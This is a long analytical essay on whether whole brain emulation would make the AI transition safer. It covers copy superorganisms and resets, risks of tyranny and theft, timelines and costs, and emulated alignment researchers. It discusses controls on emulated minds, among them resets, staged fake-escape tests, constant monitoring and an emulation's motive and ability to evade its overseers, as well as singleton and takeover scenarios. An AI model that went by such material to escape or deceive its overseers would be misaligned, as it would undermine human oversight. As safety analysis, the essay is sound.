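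Such willingness would be dangerous in a war. Shulman imagines two powers, each able to destroy the other in a surprise attack, though retaliation would kill 90 percent of the attacker's population. Self-concerned people would hold back because each would face a 90 percent chance of death. For a superorganism, losing 90 percent of its members would be no worse than everyday deletion, and it could restore them from saved states as it rebuilt its hardware. Growing back from a tenth would take about 3.3 doublings, or ten weeks if hardware doubled every three weeks, though a country that had just lost most of its factories would probably need longer. Hanson notes in his book that emulations with no fear of death would still fear the destruction that war brings, so deterrence between superorganisms would be weaker but not absent.

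The same loyal copies could also help keep the peace between two governments that distrust each other. The governments could form inspection teams with copies from both sides, run the teams inside a program whose code anyone can read, and let them send only short, public messages. Regularly resetting the inspectors would stop them from taking military secrets back to their own side, so each government could safely let them search everywhere.

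Within one country, a government could have a copy watch each resident. It could use these copies to enforce a ban on reckless experiments on emulations, to defend a liberal constitution, or to maintain a permanent tyranny. Past dictators have depended on soldiers and officials who might change sides. A dictator with emulations could staff the army, police and civil service with billions of copies of one devoted follower, and reset them before they developed doubts. Shulman concludes that superorganisms raise the risk of a singleton with terrible values but lower the risk of endless competition. He thinks humanity might do best to choose and shape the earliest emulations very carefully, because superorganisms made from them could end up in charge.

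In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson replies that this loyalty has greater drawbacks than Shulman allows. A copy that lives for an hour learns very little. If longer-lived copies adapt to different jobs, there may be no easy way to merge what they learn into one mind, so a superorganism built from a single saved state would have workers who are decent at every job but not the best at any. Keeping values identical across a large organisation is also hard. Hanson observes that in nature and in business, values match closely within one brain, less closely within a firm and hardly at all across a nation. Even perfect agreement about aims does not guarantee coordination, because people who want the same thing can still get in each other's way.

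Hanson thinks contracts, trade and property rights would achieve most of what Shulman wants at lower cost. Before being copied, an emulation could agree that the copy would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer support itself. Clans would need property rights anyway, to stop other clans from robbing or enslaving them, and applying the same rules among copies of one person would cost little more. He grants that workers copied from one highly trained emulation would coordinate somewhat better than strangers do, but sees no reason for this advantage to extend to whole civilisations.

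This reply works well for business, where innovation matters and less efficient firms fail, but it is weaker for guards. Guarding requires little innovation, and a ruler may gladly give up some efficiency for an army that cannot mutiny. Hanson himself writes in his book that strong central rule is more feasible among emulations, partly because rulers can put spurs in positions of trust.

The guards would have another weakness because they would all be copies of the same person. An argument or trick that won over one of them would probably win over the rest, and after a reset none would remember it.

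### Are human values good enough?

If copies of a few people might gain this much power, what those people are like matters a great deal. *3. Uploading*, an essay in a series on AI and ethics, calls it "flat out, dangerously false" that humans must be aligned because they have human values. It gives Stalin as a counterexample and says that wanting other people to get what they want is unusual enough to have a special name, love. Most people have a conscience, but societies still need locks and police, which work because nobody is vastly more capable than everyone else. The essay argues that people probably couldn't share a society fairly if their intelligence differed by more than a factor of two or three, unless something smarter than all of them enforced the law.

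The essay then describes a race among uploads to improve themselves. Somebody who reaches an IQ of 1,000 is still helpless if a person with Stalin's morals has reached 10,000. These numbers are only illustrative, since IQ has no real meaning at such levels. The essay argues that a dictator probably wouldn't settle for a virtual palace full of virtual servants, because dictators also want power over real people and seldom feel safe enough to retire. It concludes that only a well-aligned superhuman AI could police enhanced uploads. That reverses the usual strategy, since engineers would have to solve alignment before uploading became safe.

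The historical evidence is skewed, as the essay partly acknowledges, because most autocrats fought their way to power, and someone chosen for kindness might do better. The essay also counts an agent as aligned only if it has no selfish desires, while a tolerable ruler needs only to be decent and willing to accept limits. Even so, careful selection has to work for every emulation that becomes powerful, and one bad choice could be enough to make the strategy fail. Shulman's resets might stop power from corrupting the copies, but they wouldn't stop it from corrupting the person who decides when to reset them.

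Copying would also make elections unworkable if every copy had a vote, because anyone with enough hardware could win alone. The essay proposes that all copies of one person share a single vote. Hanson suggests weighting votes by speed, which would require intrusive monitoring and would presumably favour whoever could afford the most hardware. The essay's rule is fairer to biological humans because it would keep a billion copies from outvoting them, but the copies could still outproduce or outfight them.

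### Stolen copies and slow hardware

Laws against copying emulations do little to prevent it if criminals can copy them anyway. *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) argues that the danger depends heavily on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can enforce their rights to processor time, but it is more likely to destabilise relations between countries if processor time is easy to steal. An emulation running on stolen processors could use its time to steal more, and a small group of emulations could become enormous without earning any wages.

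A thief could also take the emulation itself. Hanson expects most emulations to dread this, because the thief could enslave them or torture them for secrets. Theft would also threaten Shulman's scheme. A rival who stole one copy of a trusted guard could try different lies and bribes on it in private, resetting it after each failure, until one worked. The rival could then use the same lie or bribe on every guard in the country.

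Whether researchers should publish their methods also depends on security. Eckersley and Sandberg think openness makes emulation safer if computers can be kept secure, presumably because no single group would have a monopoly. If computers are deeply and unavoidably insecure, openness may help attackers more. They tentatively favour open science and open-source software.

Their other main conclusion is that emulation is probably safer if it comes sooner, while processors are still slow. Early emulations would then be few and expensive, and society would have time to adjust as their numbers grew. They also suggest, with less confidence, that scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understand them may be safer, because more emulations would then exist at the start.

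In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) simulated 100,000 possible histories and recorded whether hardware, neuroscience or scanning arrived last. Hardware came last in 56 percent of them. People would then have plenty of warning, because emulations of smaller animals would come first, and a million dollars would buy at most one human emulation. In most of the rest, neuroscience or scanning came last, when hardware was already good enough. A million dollars might then immediately buy hundreds of emulations, or billions in extreme cases. If scanning came last, nearly all of them might be copies of a few people. Sandberg warns that the inputs are largely his own guesses.

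*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that all the world's AI chips at the end of 2026 could run about 2,000 emulations at once. If somebody finished the first emulation tomorrow, its copies would spread slowly. But scanning is probably decades away, and factories will keep making chips in the meantime. This is a problem for Salamon's hope of a long head start on safety research, because the hardware needed for that head start would also let the first emulation's owner make a billion copies of it.

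## Could emulations be trusted with alignment research, and would building them lower the risk?

At the 2023 workshop, a researcher who goes by davidad presented a plan that he thought might produce human uploads before 2040, given unlimited funding. In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a later dialogue with him, Sandberg and Thiergart, the host says that people who worry about AI usually want either to slow it down or to make alignment researchers more productive. Uploading might do the second by running researchers faster without otherwise changing them. OpenAI's Superalignment project also aimed to automate alignment research, but with an AI model, whereas an upload would start as a person whose colleagues already trust them.

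### Research that takes years

One worry in the dialogue is that the first uploads might resemble H.M., a patient who could not form new memories after brain surgery. H.M. could hold a conversation but could not have written a doctoral thesis.

Even an emulation that learns well would lose what it had learned at every reset. That hardly matters for a guard, but a researcher who started fresh each morning would have to catch up by reading notes, and some problems take months to understand. Mathematicians and engineers could use their own careers to estimate how much time this would take. Suppose someone solved a problem in six months, and colleagues given that person's best notes from month three would have needed another four and a half months instead of three. Each handover would then add six weeks. If resets came every three months, catching up would take half of the working time, and if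 they came every day, the researcher would never get started.

Operators could instead let one copy study for a year, examine it, and use it as the new starting point. Every later copy would then keep what it learned, but would also inherit any change in its values during that year. The examiners could miss a small change, because tests are bad at detecting them. Short runs are therefore easier to trust than long ones, but they accomplish too little to solve alignment.

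If the emulations finish the work anyway, their character will matter for the results that software can't check, such as a judgement that a theorem is about the right thing, or that a model which passed every test is still too dangerous to release. People could safely accept a formal proof even from an AI they distrust, because software can check it. The results that software can't check are also the easiest to ignore. To act on a warning about a dangerous model, a company in a race would have to delay a profitable product on the word of a few uploads who had spent a subjective decade mostly talking to each other, and whose reasoning might take humans years to follow.

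Alignment research by emulations could also advance AI capabilities. Anyone who understands AI well enough to align it will probably notice ways to make it more powerful, and Salamon already expected emulated researchers to build AGI sooner. If emulations speed up safety and capabilities equally, the world will face the same predicament sooner.

The obvious alternative is to give the work to AI models. A participant in the dialogue about davidad's plan sees an advantage in human minds, because people know roughly how they work and can recognise signs that something is seriously wrong. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* questions whether an emulated human would be more trustworthy than an AI. The memo argues that developers can see more of what happens inside a language model and will have spent far more effort designing and testing it. An inaccurate emulation might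 be "effectively drunk or insane". An emulation's operators could also read the state of every simulated neuron, but they would understand little of it. Emulated researchers might develop ethical doubts about the project, beginning with how their operators treat them.

### What the controls would do to the researcher

*AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes Emma, an emulation that a fictional company builds in 2080. She starts as an average of thousands of brain scans, so she is not a copy of anybody, and engineers adjust her for millions of subjective years before she can think coherently. In the safety tests that follow, the company tricks her into believing that she has escaped and gives her apparent chances to copy herself or exterminate her enemies. Whenever she chooses badly, it erases her memory, alters her mind and tries again. It also makes unwanted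 thoughts frightening until she stops having them. For office work, it repeatedly resets her to her most productive state, in which she believes she has just come back from a nice vacation.

Bradley and Saad list ten ways this treatment plausibly wrongs her. The company creates her for its own purposes, destroys copies of her, makes her suffer, deceives her, brainwashes her, watches her constantly, exploits her labour, confines her, stunts her abilities and gives her no political voice. Much of this list also describes the safety measures in earlier sections, such as resets, which destroy copies, and staged trials, which deceive them.

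Bradley and Saad argue that the company can't make up for the harm with pleasure, just as arranging a raise for a colleague doesn't entitle anyone to punch her. A happy later copy also can't compensate an earlier one whom the engineers deleted during testing. If every company goes ahead because a less scrupulous rival would otherwise get there first, together they create the race that they all use as an excuse. The company would need to justify its treatment of Emma even if it doubted that emulations are conscious. Given the number of copies and the length of their lives, Bradley and Saad think that even a 1 percent chance that her interests matter as much as a human's is enough to require a justification.

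Consent looks more promising for a real alignment researcher than for Emma. Emma could not agree in advance to the process that made her able to agree to things, and the company could not fully inform her while its tests depended on fooling her. A living scientist could read the whole protocol, accept some deception in general terms, as volunteers in psychology experiments do, and be scanned knowing that copies would end. This would answer a good part of the objection for as long as the copies still agreed. But a copy might change its mind years into a project, and the operators would then have to either give up a control they were counting on or have a prisoner do their safety research.

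This is a practical problem as well as a moral one. Emma tells the company she would prefer to leave and tries to escape, but security stops her and her later attempts become rare. An emulated alignment researcher might want to leave for the same reasons and would be much better at escaping, since the job is largely to work out how a mind could evade its overseers. Harsh controls also make good behaviour less informative, because prisoners have reason to behave well whether or not they accept the prison's aims. Wages, free time and a promise to pause copies instead of deleting them would weaken the motive to resist, but they would also weaken the controls.

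Bradley and Saad leave open the possibility of aligning such a mind ethically. They suggest a global moratorium on more advanced systems until there is a plan for both problems. If that is unrealistic, they would consider narrower bans, legal protections, and taxes on treatment that would be wrong if the system turned out to matter morally.

### A second transition

Whether to race to build emulations is a separate question from how to use them. In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considered three supposed advantages of getting emulations before other superhuman AI, none of which is secure. The first is that people would understand emulations' abilities better, but knowing what ordinary minds can do is little help in predicting enhanced ones. The second is that emulations would inherit human motives, but crude copies might not inherit them intact. The third is that the takeoff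 to superintelligence might be slower. That would give everyone more time to react, but it would also give rivals time to catch up, which makes a world of competing powers more likely.

If emulations came first, somebody, quite possibly an emulation, would probably still build superhuman AI later, so humanity would have to survive two transitions. If AI came first and went well, it could manage the arrival of emulations. Bostrom thought the AI transition would probably be safer in a world that already had emulations, partly because fast emulations could keep up with a rapidly improving AI. But he found it very unclear whether this made up for the risk of the extra transition. He thought the emulation route should appeal only to people who are quite pessimistic about biological humans' ability to manage AI.

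His greatest worry about promoting emulation was that the effort might produce neuromorphic AI, which borrows mechanisms from the brain without copying any individual. Engineers can copy a mechanism without understanding it, so they could build a powerful system that they don't understand. That is also true of a whole emulation, but an emulation comes with a person's motives. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, which summarises an earlier chapter of the book, notes that an AI built on only a few key insights from the brain might be "very unlike humans".

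Some invented numbers show how these considerations combine. Suppose that if other AI comes first, the risk of catastrophe is 30 percent. If emulations come first, the risk is 10 percent, followed by another 10 percent at the second transition for a world that survives the first:

1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19 percent

Success would cut the risk by 11 points. But suppose that a failed attempt produces neuromorphic AI, with a 40 percent risk. If the attempt succeeds with probability p, it breaks even when

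0.19p + 0.40(1 − p) = 0.30

p = 0.10 / 0.21 ≈ 48 percent

So an attempt with a 40 percent chance of success would make the world more dangerous, even though success itself would be very good.

It is pessimistic to assume that every failure produces neuromorphic AI. Some failures would produce only brain scans and leave the risk at 30 percent. Success lowers the risk by 11 points and a failure that produces neuromorphic AI raises it by 10, so the attempt reduces expected risk if success is at least about nine-tenths as likely as that kind of failure. The result also depends on how much safer emulations make the second transition. If they reduced its risk only from 30 to 25 percent, the total risk would be 32.5 percent, and even guaranteed success would be worse than not trying.

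### Who gets the parts?

80,000 Hours' *Whole brain emulation* warns that emulation technology could help people build less safe kinds of AI. A recent and stronger version of this argument holds that emulation research is harmful by default, because laboratories would have partial emulations long before anybody could copy a whole person. These programs would reproduce some useful mechanisms of the brain. One might model a single neuron accurately for days, and another might model a patch of mouse cortex. A partial emulation would be dangerous if it contained something that makes brains good at learning and that AI developers had not found, even if it could not talk or think. A developer could make the mouse cortex model enormously larger and train it like any other network. Flourish, a company with half a billion dollars in funding, is already looking for the brain's core algorithm.

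On this view, a complete human emulation would be very valuable, but nearly all partial progress, from 5 to 95 percent of the way there, would do harm. The obvious ways to avoid this harm don't work well. A secret project would need many specialists over many years, and they would take what they knew to their next jobs. A project that refused to study how neurons learn would produce an emulation that cannot learn, which is hardly more useful than a language model. Builders who filled the gaps with machine learning would show AI companies how to do the same.

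The argument creates a dilemma for advocates. If an emulated human could do things that AI cannot, developers could take those new abilities from its parts. If AI could already do everything that an emulation could, the emulation would add no new abilities. Advocates can reply that they want emulations because they trust them, even if AI is equally able, but then their case depends entirely on trust, which is its weakest part.

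So far AI has taken little from neuroscience. Critics attribute this to how little neuroscience has achieved, and *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that $100 million of emulation funding would bring AGI forward by only about a day. This is reassuring about a small grant, but less so about a project that gets most of the way to a working emulation, because the more a project achieves, the more it would speed up AGI.

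One reply accepts much of this criticism but defends mapping the brain's wiring. A wiring diagram shows the brain at one moment and leaves out the rules by which it learns. Tens of thousands of papers already describe the mouse cortex, and its structure is fairly uniform, so a map of the whole brain might reveal little about how the brain learns that AI developers couldn't get elsewhere.

The regions behind innate drives, by contrast, contain perhaps a few thousand distinct groups of neurons, each with a specific job such as tracking loneliness. Laboratories work out about ten groups a year, so 3,000 would take three centuries at that rate. A map could tell researchers which groups to study first, and so help explain why people care about each other. That knowledge might help someone design an AI's motives, but would be of little use to a developer who only wanted a smarter AI.

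This seems right, but a map of the whole brain would include the cortex, and publishing it would make a partial emulation easier to build. Supporters of mapping also think that even a bare-bones human map might not arrive until 2040 or 2050. And the reply is a case only for mapping the brain, not for going on to build the emulated researchers davidad wanted. A contributor to *Digital people could make AI safer* hopes for another early benefit that wouldn't require a finished emulation, fast connections between brains and computers.

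### Is there enough time?

The organisers of the 2023 workshop made their strategy conditional on AGI not being extremely close. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* predicts AGI within twenty years, and probably within five to ten. That might be long enough if the work on emulation were already nearly complete.

Schons expects the first human emulation in the late 2040s, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, but says he could easily be wrong by 20 to 50 years. In the invented example, success means completing an emulation before other AI is built. With a 2 percent chance of success, the attempt is worthwhile only if the chance of producing neuromorphic AI is below about 2.2 percent.

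Faster AI progress might also speed up emulation. Davidad ranked the steps by how soon AI could take them over. Deep learning had been speeding up neuron tracing in images since 2017. Modelling the brain's activity from its wiring would come next, followed by better microscopy and then the engineering of the microscopes. Running the factories and repairing the machines would be hardest to automate. He estimated that scanning a brain in ten years would take 600,000 microscopes at $200,000 each, or $120 billion. He thought X-ray machines might do it for $3 billion if the size and shape of synapses revealed enough about their chemistry.

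In the same conversation, Sandberg worried that a model could lack an unknown ingredient without anyone noticing. AI assistants could check the simulator, the scan and the biological data all at once, but somebody would still have to suspect that something was missing, and a flexible enough model might fit the data so well that nobody would. He was speaking in 2023, and AI has become much better at research since then, but it still can't make cells grow faster. Schons doubts that AI's gains would multiply across dozens of sequential steps, many of them limited by chemistry.

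*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates how long it would take to emulate a human brain if AGI arrived tomorrow. Learning the rules by which neurons change would take three to twelve months, because each batch of laboratory-grown neurons needs one to three months to mature. Testing the method on mice would take another two to four months, and scanning a human would take two to four more. A total of six months would be very optimistic, and more than a year is more likely. The AI that made the work possible would keep improving during that time, so emulated researchers would arrive after the most dangerous part of the transition had begun, and perhaps after it had ended.

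They could still matter if governments stopped AI development near the human level and kept it stopped until emulations were ready. The memo gives a 10 percent chance that emulations would be useful at all and, if so, a 10 percent chance that the geopolitical situation would permit such a moratorium. It then estimates that $100 million spent now would bring emulations forward by about nine days, which adds 0.3 percentage points to the chance that they arrive before the moratorium collapses. If arriving in time reduced the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, the benefit would be

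0.1 × 0.1 × 0.003 × 0.1 = 3 in a million

Every input is a guess. Assuming that emulations were certain to be useful would make the answer ten times larger, but that would still be a small return on $100 million.

Some reasons to start early do not depend on winning a race. In *Hurry Or Delay Ems?*, Hanson mentions the view that people will not think seriously about emulations until they see somebody trying to build them. Eckersley and Sandberg wanted emulations to come while processors were still slow. But AI companies are buying processors as fast as factories can make them, and emulation researchers cannot slow that down.
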